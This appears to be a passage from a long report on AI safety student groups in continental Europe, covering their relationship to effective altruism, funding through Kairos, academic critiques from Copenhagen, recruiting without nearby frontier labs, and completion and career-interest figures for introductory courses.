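Leonard Bereska explained the origins of the Amsterdam group without mentioning effective altruism. Progress in his own field worried him, and he told Stoop that he expected language models to "automate most of my current research activities in the future". AI Safety Amsterdam describes itself as affiliated with the University of Amsterdam and names no EA organisation or funder. The founders already had colleagues, lecturers they could approach and a building to meet in, so they needed an EA chapter less than a few second-year students would.

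However, the group isn't entirely separate from the movement. *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum* listed it among the country's "EA-adjacent" groups in November 2023, although the forum's organisers chose that label and the group may not have. The September 2023 talk with OpenAI researchers, held the month the Amsterdam group started, also came about partly through an EA chapter. Jelle Donders led the event, which took place at four Dutch universities at once. The Eindhoven chapter later offered what is evidently the recording as a session that "we organized".

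AI Safety Amsterdam shares events and a style of course with EA groups, but there is no sign of formal membership or a common funder. Effective Altruism Amsterdam also runs its own AI events at the same university. Eighteen people signed up for one of them, *Should we pause AI?*, which brought a speaker from PauseAI to a campus seminar room. The invitation doesn't mention AI Safety Amsterdam, which suggests that the two groups don't work closely together.

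### Who pays

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used to fund both EA groups and AI safety groups. It first passed its EA group funding to CEA, then in July 2025 closed its university programme and handed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos. It stressed that it valued student groups as much as before, but thought that organisers do better with active support and that Kairos could provide more of it.

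*Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) gives Kairos's account of the new arrangement. Groups would get about as much money as before and face a similar standard for acceptance. But Kairos would fund only groups focused on AI safety or policy, and it told EA groups to apply to CEA. An AI safety group inside an EA chapter, like the one in Lausanne, would presumably have to apply separately from its parent.

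Each organiser applies individually. According to Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026), the application took about an hour, including a recording of answers to two short questions, and decisions were due within a week of the deadline. Successful applicants get a mentor who has run a group before, workshops on topics such as campus publicity, and a budget for expenses such as computing power and pizza, according to Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship*. Graduate students can also ask for a stipend for their own time. Experienced organisers who don't want a mentor can apply for money alone.

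Most groups receive a payment card with a spending limit instead of a grant. A partner non-profit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, takes legal responsibility for the money, which spares the students some tax and paperwork. Groups with their own legal entity do get grants, but Kairos warns that being an official university club doesn't count as having one. This matters in the Netherlands, where universities often expect a group to register as a foundation before it can use their facilities. In 2022 a notary charged between €500 and €800 for registration, which could have used up EA Netherlands' entire starting grant.

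It is unclear how much of this support reaches continental Europe, because Kairos gives no breakdown by country for the 51 universities in its autumn 2025 round. The only continental student quoted on the programme's website is Carola, from the University of Turin. Her testimonial may refer to an earlier round, since another testimonial there is about the programme that Pathfinder replaced.

The directory of groups lists about 17 continental university groups that weren't inactive in March 2026. Even if all of them had sent a fellow the previous autumn, they would have made up a third of the 51 universities. The real share is probably well below that, because they are unlikely to have all applied and got in, although the directory also misses some groups.

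Kairos's partner effort to start new groups has focused more clearly on the United States. All 36 universities on the priority list that Chin and Rodskog published in July 2026 are American. Asked in the comments whether the scheme was "US only", Chin said it had initially focused there because the team was small, knew American campuses best and thought the country mattered most. Chin added that the scheme was "trending towards" a global operation and that the team would already take foreign leads, if only to connect them with the right people.

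The method is close to the one EA Netherlands used four years earlier. The team searches for a likely founder, holds an introductory call, helps find co-organisers and prepares the founder to apply for longer-term support. Chin and Rodskog argue that without such a search, a group forms only if a student already knows about AI safety, has heard that support exists and is willing to take on the work alone. In continental Europe, EA chapters have sometimes found and encouraged such students. A student in Stockholm or Copenhagen can't yet count on Kairos's partners for this. German students have a better chance because SAIGE has been helping new groups start.

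### The argument for separating the two communities

In 2025 an organiser who planned to build up European AI safety work from Zurich argued that the AI safety and effective altruism (EA) communities should separate. The organiser accepted that AI safety had gained a lot from EA's conferences, offices and networks, which let a young field grow quickly without building its own, but objected that so much discussion of AI now took place at EA groups and conferences.

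The organiser argued that this limits whom the field can reach, because nobody can advertise an EA conference to outsiders as an AI safety conference. It also harms the chapters, which are supposed to be "cause neutral", comparing ways of doing good without favouring one in advance. A chapter full of AI events no longer looks neutral, and students better suited to other causes may leave. Separate groups could still send people to each other, and the organiser saw no major disadvantage except the cost of running more organisations.

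The claim about reach is plausible but hard to test. The OpenAI talk drew more than 1,500 people across the four Dutch universities, so a chapter can clearly help to reach outsiders. But most of them surely came because of OpenAI's name, and the publicity may hardly have mentioned EA. The panel in Lausanne, where the link to the chapter came near the end of the invitation, drew 72 people, while the chapter event in Amsterdam drew 18. But the panel had well-known professors and the Amsterdam event had an activist, so the difference in attendance is weak evidence about the effect of the EA name. The Amsterdam chapter did tell people that they needed no prior knowledge of effective altruism, presumably because it feared that some would otherwise stay away.

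More students may also have been unfamiliar with EA than disliked it. In 2022 Dutch organisers cited research in which only 14.5% of students sympathetic to the movement's ideas knew what it was. This was before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt late that year. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised the movement large sums. EA has probably become better known and less liked since the bankruptcy.

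Some of the damage may come from how student groups recruit, whatever they call themselves. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, a critique from someone sympathetic to EA, argues that student groups drive away some of the people the movement most needs. They try to engage as many newcomers as possible at the expense of careful thinking, which is harder to measure. An independent AI safety group that judged itself by course sign-ups could make the same mistake.

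A new group can also find a host other than an EA chapter. *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* describes a group whose founders launched it as part of an AI group. They list this first among their lessons, though they have since said that they no longer endorse everything they wrote. *AI safety university groups* makes the related claim that such groups reach students whom EA chapters miss, but this claim is more about the groups' results than their name.

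AI events could crowd out other causes in a chapter that runs only a few events a term. The Zurich organiser considered the defence that AI may matter so much more than other causes that even a neutral chapter would promote it. One answer was that people differ in what they are good at. Even if AI is the most important cause, a talented animal welfare campaigner may do more good in that field than as a reluctant AI researcher.

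The organiser's other answer was that humanity has to avoid every existential threat, so people should divide their attention among them in proportion to how likely each one is. This is a poor rule because an extra volunteer does the most good on useful work that nobody else is doing, whether the threat is likely or unlikely. If a thousand people already worked on the most likely threat and nobody on the second most likely, a new volunteer might well choose the second.

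No continental chapter appears to publish how its events divide between causes, so it's hard to say how far AI has crowded out the others. In 2022 the Dutch chapters ran shortened courses that, if anything, had too little material on AI. A separate AI safety group helps only if the chapter then leaves the subject to that group. Amsterdam has had both for years, and the chapter still holds evenings on pausing AI.

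People who want to keep the communities together can reply that chapters supply the organisers, rooms and motivation that new groups need. Under the organiser's own plan, some volunteers for local groups would come from EA chapters. The founders in Vancouver spent a year struggling to book rooms, while Zurich AI Safety shares its calendar with EA Switzerland, which has office space in the city. An EA course also gives students reasons to care about people they will never meet, a concern that a technical reading list may presuppose.

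Amsterdam's group started without any of this, so a chapter isn't essential. But its founders were doctoral researchers at a large AI faculty, an advantage few student founders have. Depending on a chapter is also risky, because chapters are student groups too and can collapse when their organisers graduate or lose interest. When EA Netherlands announced its new groups, an observer objected that a similar push in another city had seemed to work for one semester, but everything was gone by the next, and asked for predictions. The organisers replied that they saw a 75% chance of at least seven groups still being active in 2024.

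The reply is strongest on resources. The organiser considered only the money needed for extra infrastructure, but volunteers' time is often scarcer, as groups in the Dutch forum found when they couldn't staff even a few small working groups. Splitting one committee of six into two committees of three could leave both too weak to survive the summer. A new group in a small city would do better to use its own name and advertise to everyone, but still borrow the chapter's room and its keenest members.

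Funders have partly separated the two kinds of group by sending EA groups to CEA and AI safety groups to Kairos. But an opportunities board on the EA movement's website lists Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* (2025) as a route to "direct/increased engagement with EA".

### The critique from Copenhagen

Researchers at the University of Copenhagen have a broader objection that separate committees wouldn't resolve. They ask whether AI safety is an ideology, roughly a worldview presented as neutral research. The fullest list of criticisms is in the Center for Philosophy of AI's *CFP* (2026), the call for papers for a workshop on "critical AI safety". It describes a field that has rich donors and political influence but lacks the basic standards of an established discipline. In its account, experts define artificial general intelligence differently, give very different odds of catastrophe and often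 publish on forums without peer review.

The call also describes the field as part of a white, male, Western culture centred on Silicon Valley, and asks whose future such people have in mind. It repeats accusations of eugenics and classism without saying who made them or on what evidence. One of its questions, about the community's recruiting strategies and "what makes them so successful", applies directly to student groups.

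Some of these charges are fair. A student who takes an introductory course will read a lot that no journal has reviewed. The point about odds is weaker. If experts disagree wildly about the chance of a catastrophe, nobody knows what it is, and that is no reason to assume it is low. The social background of the people in a field doesn't settle whether their arguments are right, though it can easily affect which problems they notice.

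*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) is the most developed Copenhagen work so far. It compares a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could wipe out humanity; a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on harm to marginalised people. It examines each text's vision of the future, view of society, role for technology and position on how much people can still change.

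Oldenburg and Papyshev concluded that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all hold deterministic views of AI. MIRI foresees extinction, Andreessen abundance and DAIR deepening injustice, and each treats the outcome as more or less fixed unless people adopt their remedy. Oldenburg and Papyshev worry that this leaves governments choosing between extremes, and prefer policies that officials adjust as they see what AI systems do in practice. The European Union's AI Act instead sorts systems into risk categories in advance, so a system labelled "low-risk" could still cause harm in an unexpected setting.

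The comparison is useful because it holds critics of AI safety to the same standard as its supporters. But someone who warns that "this will happen unless we act" normally believes that people can act, and is no more a fatalist than a doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking. The advice to watch and adjust also assumes that the first serious failure will be small enough to learn from, which MIRI denies. The study uses one text for each camp, so it can't show what students in Delft or Lausanne believe. MIRI is among the most pessimistic organisations in the field, while Zurich AI Safety gave its members readings both for and against a pause.

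Oldenburg has since continued the project in her doctoral research. She was to present preliminary work on gender and the field's assumptions about intelligence, as well as these imagined futures, at a seminar announced in the Center for Philosophy of AI's *Dismantling AI Safety* (2026), with two professors responding. The workshop was scheduled for 1–2 October 2026, and the center's *1st Critical AI Safety Workshop* (2026) lists one organiser from the University of Amsterdam and three from Copenhagen. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Critical AI Safety Workshop* (2026) records a grant of 66,000 Danish kroner, about €9,000. Kairos had just raised $50 million, and this difference partly supports the complaint about where the money is.

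*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imaginary American student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides to work on AI risk and ends up building language models at a technology company. It argues that effective altruism and related ideas hold together a community that shapes its members' morals, their careers and what they accept as knowledge. This is the criticism that student organisers should take most seriously, because a newcomer may get the arguments, the friends and the job advice from the same few people. However, the student is hypothetical, and the evidence comes from online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

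Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Antwerp, 2023) criticised the movement for using "doing good" in a deliberately ambiguous way. A chapter that advertises itself as "doing good" but mostly holds AI events would be open to this objection. Students who join a group with "AI safety" in its name at least know its focus, so the criticism gives organisers another reason to separate these groups from effective altruism chapters.

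Jascha Bareis and colleagues in Fribourg reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found a fragmented debate with bold and often unsubstantiated claims, according to Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026). This suggests that peer review alone won't improve arguments as much as the Copenhagen call implies.

No student group or funder appears to have answered the Copenhagen researchers directly. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026), a philosophy paper, is the closest thing to a reply. It reconstructs and assesses three common objections to the existential-risk view so that both sides can argue about the same premises. One objection, the "distraction argument", is that fear of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harm. Views also differ within the University of Copenhagen, since one of its assistant professors was the keynote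 speaker at the first Danish AI Safety Conference.

The Center for Philosophy of AI's *1st Workshop on Critical AI Safety* (2026) lists talks on LessWrong, on AI safety as a tool of "AI hegemony" and on gatecrashers at an AI safety conference, but no talk title mentions student groups. Researchers could start studying how these groups recruit by looking at their posters, syllabuses and invitations, most of which are public. The groups could help by publishing who funds them, which most could do in one line on a website.

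## Recruiting where no frontier lab is nearby

Researchers at a nearby frontier lab could give talks to a student group, mentor its members and lead course discussions. The lab could also offer internships, and students who met its staff would see that people earn a living from AI safety work. Groups in Delft, Groningen and Saarbrücken have operated without a lab in town. No study compares recruitment near a lab with recruitment far from one, so nobody knows how much this holds them back.

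### Which labs have offices on the continent

All three of the best-known frontier labs now have offices in continental Europe, but most of those offices exist to win and support customers.

Anthropic has spread furthest. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would open an office in Milan and listed its other European offices as London, Dublin, Paris, Zurich and Munich. The Milan team's job is to work with Italian companies and developers. Anthropic (2025) described Paris and Munich as hubs for commercial growth, policy work and partnerships, though it said its European workforce as a whole would include researchers. The vacancies on Anthropic's *Join our team* in spring 2026 fit the commercial description, with sales jobs in Munich and jobs in both cities for engineers who help customers use its models. Its research vacancies on the continent were all in Zurich.

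OpenAI opened its first office in continental Europe in Paris in November 2024 and said the team would work closely with French businesses, institutions and developers (OpenAI, 2024). Sifted reported that the office would be largely commercial, but that OpenAI also planned to hire some researchers there. OpenAI gave similar reasons for opening an office in Munich (OpenAI, 2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets up shop in Munich*, the staff there would work on sales, development, communications and policy, and build ties with German universities.

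Zurich is different because Anthropic has an office there, which it calls "research-focused". One of the office's teams does pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a language model. That team works mainly on models that can handle more than text, according to Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training*. Anthropic has also advertised in Zurich for research engineers in post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* lists alignment and safety among the aims of that work.

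Google DeepMind (2026) advertised in March for a research scientist in Zurich to work on the safety of its Gemini models, which is the clearest example of a safety job at a frontier lab on the continent. OpenAI's position is less clear. It started its Zurich office with three former Google DeepMind researchers, according to heise online's *OpenAI opens office in Switzerland*. But OpenAI's more recent advertisement, *Forward Deployed Engineer*, is for someone to help customers use its models, so OpenAI may do less research in Zurich than it first intended.

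In the table, a dash means that the companies' announcements and advertisements mention no office in that city.

| City | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | Research | Opened with researchers; now also hires for customer work | Research, including safety |
| Paris | Mainly commercial and policy | Mainly commercial, some research planned | Office; type of work not stated |
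| Munich | Mainly commercial and policy | Sales, development, communications, policy | – |
| Milan | Work with companies and developers | – | – |
| Brussels | – | Some staff; type of work not stated | – |

No frontier lab is listed for the Netherlands, Aachen or Saarbrücken, so students there have none nearby. Munich and Paris each have a lab, but hardly anyone at either seems to do the work that the student groups talk about.

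### Zurich compared with Delft and Groningen

If having a lab nearby made recruitment much easier, Zurich is where it should show.

Anthropic's Zurich team is still small. Inside IT's *Anthropic mietet 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2026) reported in late November that about 20 people on LinkedIn said they were developing AI for the company in the city, and that roughly half of them had arrived in the previous six months. A team this small and new can't give many evening talks. Anthropic has reportedly leased space for about 150 desks in the old main post office, ready in the first half of 2027, though nobody has officially confirmed the tenant. If the reports are right, a student who starts at ETH Zurich in autumn 2027 could have a much larger lab nearby than a student who graduated in 2026 did.

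Jobs at frontier labs are also hard to get. For a post in Zurich, Google DeepMind asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience and 15 years of leading a research agenda (*Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind*, 2026). That is an extreme case, but a student who lives near the office is no better qualified than one in Groningen.

Zurich AI Safety's plans suggest that it had received little help from nearby technology companies and ETH researchers. In spring 2026 the group was run by seven volunteers and had funding for a full-time director. It wanted the director to contact staff at Google and other technology companies, and to identify professors and doctoral researchers at ETH whose work bears on AI safety. The group would not need a paid director for either task if lab researchers were already mentoring its students. This is an inference from a job description, and some researchers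 may well come to events in their free time.

Unlike Delft's group, this one has staff of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, working nearby. They use PEAKS, the coworking space where the director was to have a desk. Sharing a workspace with a dozen safety researchers may help a student group more than having a lab across the city, although it is unclear how many Apollo staff work there.

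Munich gives further reason to doubt that a nearby lab helps student groups. Two frontier labs have offices in the city, but the directory lists no active AI safety student group there. Groningen has no lab, and the directory's editors rate its group "very active". When Anthropic announced its Munich office, it promised to support two hackathons, and it gave that support to TUM.ai, the large student association for applied AI. An office that sells AI products has more reason to sponsor students who build things with them than to look for a handful of students who want to discuss loss of control. However, both Munich offices date from 2025 or later, so they have had little time to affect student groups, and two cities are far too few to settle the matter.

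### What Dutch organisers reported in November 2023

The best evidence about recruiting without a nearby lab comes from the Netherlands. HenningB and James Herbert, who helped start a national forum for the country's AI safety groups, asked the organisers for attendance figures and published the answers in *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum* on 21 November 2023.

| City | Completed the introductory course | Attended hackathons |
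|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 20 | 6 |
| Delft | 48 | 55 |
| Groningen | 40 | 7 |
| Tilburg | 19 | 6 |
| Utrecht | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 162 | 74 |

The organisers supplied these running totals themselves. They didn't say how many people had applied or dropped out, so the figures don't measure retention. It is also unclear whether someone who went to two hackathons was counted twice. The Amsterdam group was only about two months old, so some of its 20 may have taken an earlier course in the city. The true national totals were probably higher, because the table omits Eindhoven, whose organisers belonged to the forum and had hosted hackathons.

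In a country with no frontier lab, 162 people had finished a course, most of them within about two years, so a lab is evidently not needed to get students interested. Delft accounted for three quarters of the hackathon attendance, while Utrecht had 35 course graduates but no hackathon attendance. The most likely explanation is that Delft's organisers kept hosting hackathons on campus and Utrecht's did not.

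Growth may have slowed afterwards, at least in Groningen. AISIG's *Courses*, written when the group switched textbooks for 2024–25, still listed the total as "40+", almost the same number the group had given the forum. Either very few people finished the course in between, or nobody had updated the figure.

The organisers' difficulties came after the course. When asked what was holding them back, they mentioned a shortage of academics willing to support projects, practical projects for students, and AI safety jobs in the Netherlands and abroad. They also complained that groups didn't coordinate or tell each other about opportunities, that they had no shared account of how their work was supposed to help, and that the media treated catastrophic risk as taboo, and some wanted more activism.

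A frontier lab in Delft might have supplied a few mentors and some jobs, but that would have solved only part of the problem. The organisers thought jobs were scarce internationally, and in 2023 a student from London would have faced the same shortage, though with more local employers to try. In its conclusions, the forum put limited organisational capacity first, because volunteers ran many of the groups.

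The forum then set three objectives. It planned to have a strategy for approaching established academics by the end of March 2024. It also planned to try three activities for course graduates, such as a mentorship programme, and hold a national event for at least 200 people, both by the end of June. Small working groups were to carry this out. After the second meeting, it was clear that the members had no time for working groups, and the organisers expected to keep sharing information but not pursue the objectives.

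### What has changed since

Organisers from Eindhoven, Tilburg and Rotterdam later joined EA Netherlands, ENAIS and a BlueDot Impact employee in looking for someone to found and run a national body for the Dutch groups. They offered a full-time salary of €45,000 to €78,000 but had not yet secured the money. The Dutch Network for AI Safety appears to be the result, since ENAIS says it helped set the network up. BlueDot Impact co-hosted the launch, a networking evening much smaller than the national event the forum had hoped for.

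Mentors are still scarce. In 2026 AI Safety Amsterdam was asking for researchers to supervise its students, more than two years after the forum had named the same shortage. Projects are somewhat easier to find, because Groningen started research and discussion groups in late 2024 and Amsterdam has a small interpretability team. Students can also approach a few Dutch organisations for work. The founders of the national body listed Timaeus, Catalyze, the Existential Risk Observatory and the Legal Safety Lab among those it should support.

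Frontier labs have also opened offices in continental Europe. OpenAI had none there at the time of the survey, and Anthropic's Zurich office dates from early 2025. A Dutch graduate with research experience could now work in Zurich instead of moving to London or California, but this doesn't help a second-year student in Groningen who needs a supervisor by February.

### What groups use instead

Speakers are the easiest benefit of a nearby lab to replace. In 2023, a video session with OpenAI researchers reached at least 1,500 people in Amsterdam, Delft, Eindhoven and Groningen, roughly nine times as many as had finished the course in the whole country. A nearby lab would probably not have drawn a larger audience. The session took the researchers one evening, and they would have been unlikely to visit all four universities in person.

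A remote speaker can't stay to chat afterwards, though, which may be when an undecided student asks how to get started. The forum's figures don't show how many of the 1,500 came to anything else. A group that books a famous guest needs something to offer the audience the same evening. AI Safety Saarland did this well when Jan Kirchner of Anthropic opened its first semester. The organisers also put the talk on Zoom, left time for group discussion and presented the semester's programme, so anyone he had convinced could find out what to join before going home.

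Mentors are much harder to replace, because a student needs the same one for months. Amsterdam's doctoral researchers looked for them inside the university. Leonard Bereska told Stoop that competition in AI research on the science campus could get in the way of collaboration, and that the university, like many others, put most emphasis on making AI more capable. A student who wants to write a thesis on how a model might deceive people has to find a supervisor with a different focus. Researchers at a nearby lab wouldn't have to follow exam regulations, but they would be limited by their employers, deadlines and confidentiality. There is no public record of any lab's staff in Zurich regularly mentoring students from the local group.

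Good discussion leaders don't have to come from a lab either. Most groups promote former participants, and in the Netherlands experienced organisers have also brought their knowledge to groups in other cities. Jelle Donders, who led the OpenAI event, founded the groups in both Eindhoven and Tilburg, and AI Safety Amsterdam has an adviser who used to lead reading groups in Delft. This works because Dutch cities are close together, but several groups may then depend on the same few people. AISIG added a question session and networking event with AI safety experts to its course, so a student facilitator can save the questions nobody could answer for the experts.

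Internships have no real local substitute, and Zurich has less of an advantage here than one would expect. Anthropic's fellows programme, which has an AI safety track, offered places in London, Ontario and the United States in spring 2026 but none in continental Europe, so a student in Zurich would have had to leave home just like a student in Delft. Zurich AI Safety planned for its director to point people towards outside programmes such as MATS and ERA, which give newcomers to the field a research mentor, and SPAR, which does the same remotely. Students in Groningen can apply to all of these on the same terms, but they may have no one to tell them that the programmes exist. A group can do that with just a mailing list.

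### Proof that the career exists

Students need some reason to believe that AI safety could be a job. In Zurich, newspapers now help to give them one. In *Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic in Zürich*, Benn (2026) reported in the tabloid Blick that Anthropic was offering salaries of up to 680,000 francs a year in the city. A student group at Delft can't make the prospect of a job as convincing with posters.

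The headline advertises work at an AI company, which may not be safety work. Much of what Anthropic does in Zurich makes models more capable. Some people in the field think it is good to have safety-minded engineers in such jobs, and others think their work brings the danger closer. A student group near a lab has to deal with this disagreement in practice because some of its members will apply for these jobs, while the group in Groningen can treat it as a discussion topic.

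Zurich AI Safety and BlueDot Impact hosted Zurich AI Safety Day on 27 September 2025, which included a fair where students could talk to organisations in the field. BlueDot Impact named five in its invitation: the British government's AI Security Institute; the research organisations FAR.AI, Apollo Research and Palisade Research; and Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability. The hosts said that all the participating organisations were hiring and looking for collaborators. Speakers also described how they had moved into AI safety from other careers, and parallel sessions covered technical alignment and governance.

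None of the five is a frontier lab. They came to Zurich because the organisers invited them and, with more than 350 applicants, could promise a room full of suitable people. Organisers in Delft or Amsterdam could do the same if they had enough money and someone to spend months on it. *Save the date* (Santos, mariuswenk and patrickwidmann, 2026) claims that others in Europe were already copying the format, and gives a target of more than 30 organisations for the 2026 edition. Most participants in 2025 reported "concrete next steps", but this is hard to interpret because the phrase could mean a job interview for one person and a link to a reading list for another.

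Bereska approached lecturers in Amsterdam about covering AI safety in their courses. This reached students who had never heard of the subject, whereas a fair reaches people who already care enough to apply. Lecturers and committees there normally design courses out of students' sight, and Bereska wasn't sure that anyone had managed something like this before, but the lecturers were more open than he had expected. A lecture in a compulsory course shows students that their own university takes the problem seriously, including those who would never go to a club's evening event. Nobody appears to have counted how many of the group's members first heard about AI safety in class. The method also depends on having a doctoral researcher who can ask colleagues, and an undergraduate making the same request might have got a different answer.

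Groups can also recruit students who don't need a lab nearby. AISIG created its governance cohort partly for its many students with a legal background. Someone who wants to help enforce the EU's AI Act will look for work in Brussels, at a regulator or in a ministry, and a continental university such as Groningen is a good starting point for all of them. ENAIS gave the AI Act as one reason for having a network specific to Europe. AISIG does need to find these students speakers from government as well as from companies, and its best-attended events so far have featured a lab.

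### Leave for a hub, or build something at home

Organisers have to decide what to tell a student who has finished the course and wants to continue. One option is to suggest that the student move to a hub.

The case for moving is strongest in technical alignment. In spring 2026, Anthropic's vacancies for alignment scientists were in San Francisco and London. Constantin (2026) reported in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* that Anthropic, OpenAI and other American companies were taking record amounts of office space in London. A student who moves can meet more researchers in a month than the Dutch groups could find as mentors in a year, and can hear about jobs before they are advertised.

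The student faces high rents, and most EU citizens also have to apply for a visa. The student must also compete with people from everywhere else who have had the same idea. Constantin also described how the boom was squeezing British start-ups, and small safety organisations may find it just as hard to match the labs' pay.

The group also loses when its most committed member leaves, because that person is usually next year's best facilitator. If every good student from Delft leaves, nobody stays to become the senior mentor who, according to the forum, was missing, and the next good student has one more reason to go. Nobody has measured how many leave, but people in France have a similar worry about engineers in general. An OpenAI representative told Sifted that the brightest people trained there often still went to Silicon Valley, and that the Paris office would let some of them stay.

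The other answer is to take the work into local universities and institutions. Each person who does this makes the area a little less dependent on video calls from California. Someone who starts a doctorate in Amsterdam can supervise a master's student within a year or two, and a lawyer at a Dutch ministry can explain to a cohort how a regulation came about.

Staying is slow and can be lonely. Amsterdam's research hub still has only one supervisor. A doctoral student in a department focused mainly on making models more capable may drift towards the topics colleagues publish on. Local organising jobs are scarce and short-term. Zurich AI Safety offered its director 75,000 francs a year on a 14-month contract, about a ninth of the top salary that Blick reported for Anthropic in the same city. The comparison is unfair because it compares a starting organiser with the lab's best-paid researchers,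 but a talented graduate in Zurich will probably make it anyway.

The two answers conflict less if people go to a hub for a few months and then come back. A technical student from Groningen could spend a summer on a fellowship in London and return to write a thesis, with a contact who might agree to co-supervise it. A law student may have no reason to leave. Groups could also ask members who move away for good to lead one session a term by video, which takes a couple of hours and lets newcomers hear from someone who started in the same group.

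## What the groups achieve

In 2022 organisers based their case for AI safety student groups on four claims: most able students would otherwise never come across the subject, a course changes what some of them plan to do, those plans lead to work in the field, and this costs less than finding people in other ways. The case depends on all four. A course that inspires many students achieves little if nobody will hire them, and nothing if they would have found the subject by themselves.

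The fullest figures from continental Europe come from AIS Collab Germany, which published results for two rounds of its introductory course.

### How many people finish a course

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 118 | 83 | 201 |
| Attended at least once | 63 | 60 | 123 |
| Completed | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| Completed, as a share of applicants | 25% | 46% | 34% |
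| Completed, as a share of those who attended | 48% | 63% | 55% |

Of the 118 people who applied that winter, 55 never came to a meeting, so the completion rate is nearly twice as high among attendees as among applicants. An organiser deciding how many facilitators to recruit needs the rate among applicants, because it accounts for people who never come. The rate among attendees is better evidence of whether the course holds people's interest. Both rates rose in summer 2024, when a larger share of applicants turned up and a larger share of attendees stayed to the end.

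People could complete the course without coming every week. In summer 2024, attendance fell to about 38% in weeks six and seven. If that is a percentage of the 60 people who ever attended, about 23 came, so at least 15 of the 38 who completed the course must have missed a session around then.

In January 2025, Evander H. and colleagues advertised a completion rate of 63% "in recent cohorts". That figure covers only the summer 2024 round and is a share of attendees. The spring 2025 round hadn't started, and the combined rate for the two German rounds is 55%. AI Safety Collab repeated the 63% figure when it signed up local organisers for the spring round, and ENAIS did the same for the summer round.

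The advertisements also gave an average satisfaction of 8.9 out of 10. That matches the winter 2023 score for "community feeling". The same participants rated their likelihood of recommending the course at about 7.8, and the summer 2024 participants rated theirs at about 7. If the 8.9 comes from the community question, the label "satisfaction" overstates what it measured. By December 2025 ENAIS and colleagues were advertising 54% completion and a rating of 9.5 out of 10, without saying which rounds or which denominator they had used. A new group would do better to plan around the 54% completion rate.

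The spring 2025 round was much larger. 372 people applied, and the organisers accepted 312. AIS Collab Germany reports that 76% of those accepted became active participants, compared with 73% in summer 2024. These percentages don't show an improvement, because the 2024 figure counts people who attended a session and the 2025 figure counts people whom the organisers assigned to a group.

AIS Collab Germany doesn't report separate results for the few groups that met in person. The completion rates therefore describe an online course that local groups helped to advertise. Rates may be higher or lower in cohorts that meet in person, such as the one in Lausanne, which eats dinner together.

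The nearest comparison for in-person courses is the programme at Harvard and MIT in late 2022. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that the programme enrolled about 130 of more than 230 applicants, and that about 60 were still attending at the time of writing. That is 46% of those enrolled and about 26% of applicants, almost the same as the German winter round. The match is partly coincidence, because the American course was still running, its organisers had turned many applicants away, and "enrolled" is a looser term than "attended at least once". Retention was clearly worse at MIT, which had no office for the meetings and started later in the term. Experienced researchers led almost every group at Harvard and MIT, yet more than half of the participants left, so a volunteer in Aachen who loses half a cohort has probably not done anything unusually wrong.

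### Would students have found the subject anyway?

Effective Altruism at Georgia Tech, in Atlanta, taught the standard course to 33 people in spring 2022. Its organisers reported that about 30 of them had no previous contact with the EA group, and took this as a sign that AI safety courses reach new people. However, the group was only about six months old when the course began, so hardly anyone on campus could have had much contact with it. Students could also have already known about AI safety from YouTube or a blog.

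AIS Collab Germany asked participants more directly. About half of the winter respondents said they would not have engaged with AI safety material or programmes without the course, and about a quarter of the summer respondents said something similar. The published summary gives this as 25–50% of participants, but only about 18 of the 63 winter participants and about 8 of the 60 summer participants answered the survey. The percentages therefore come from roughly nine people in winter and two in summer.

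The eight summer respondents were probably not a random sample. Even if they had been, two out of eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 3% to 65%. Anyone would also struggle to say what they would have read over the next few years if they hadn't joined a course.

The claim was also easier to defend in 2022 than it is now. Bergal (2026) writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, whereas they now more often encounter the subject directly. Bergal works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and strongly favours funding student groups. If students now hear about AI risk from the news, they have less need for a group to introduce them to it. A group can still give them somewhere to discuss it, and perhaps help them make a decision sooner. Catherine Brewer, a colleague of Bergal's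 who had been active in Oxford's EA group, guessed that having people there who already thought about AI safety made her take it seriously about six months sooner. By that estimate, the group had a real effect, but a far smaller one than if it had been responsible for her whole career.

### Does a course change people's plans?

After the Georgia Tech course, about 15 of the 33 participants planned to work in AI safety. Nobody appears to have asked about their plans beforehand, and students who sign up for eight weeks of AI safety readings may already have been considering such work.

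The German figures have the same weakness. About 25% of respondents in each round reported an interest in an AI safety career, which was four or five people in winter and about two in summer. The organisers also counted an internship or a thesis as a career path. About 15 of the 60 summer participants were interested if the respondents were typical, but only about two (3%) were if nobody who ignored the survey was interested.

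*Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* covers 61 participants in AGI Safety Fundamentals. The vast majority said they would next look for a job, internship or fellowship, though many students would say the same at the end of any course.

Lucy and Josh anonymously surveyed participants at the first and last sessions of their introductory course in Vancouver, asking how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The mean rating rose from 3.41 among 22 respondents to 3.69 among 16, and the median was 3.5 both times.

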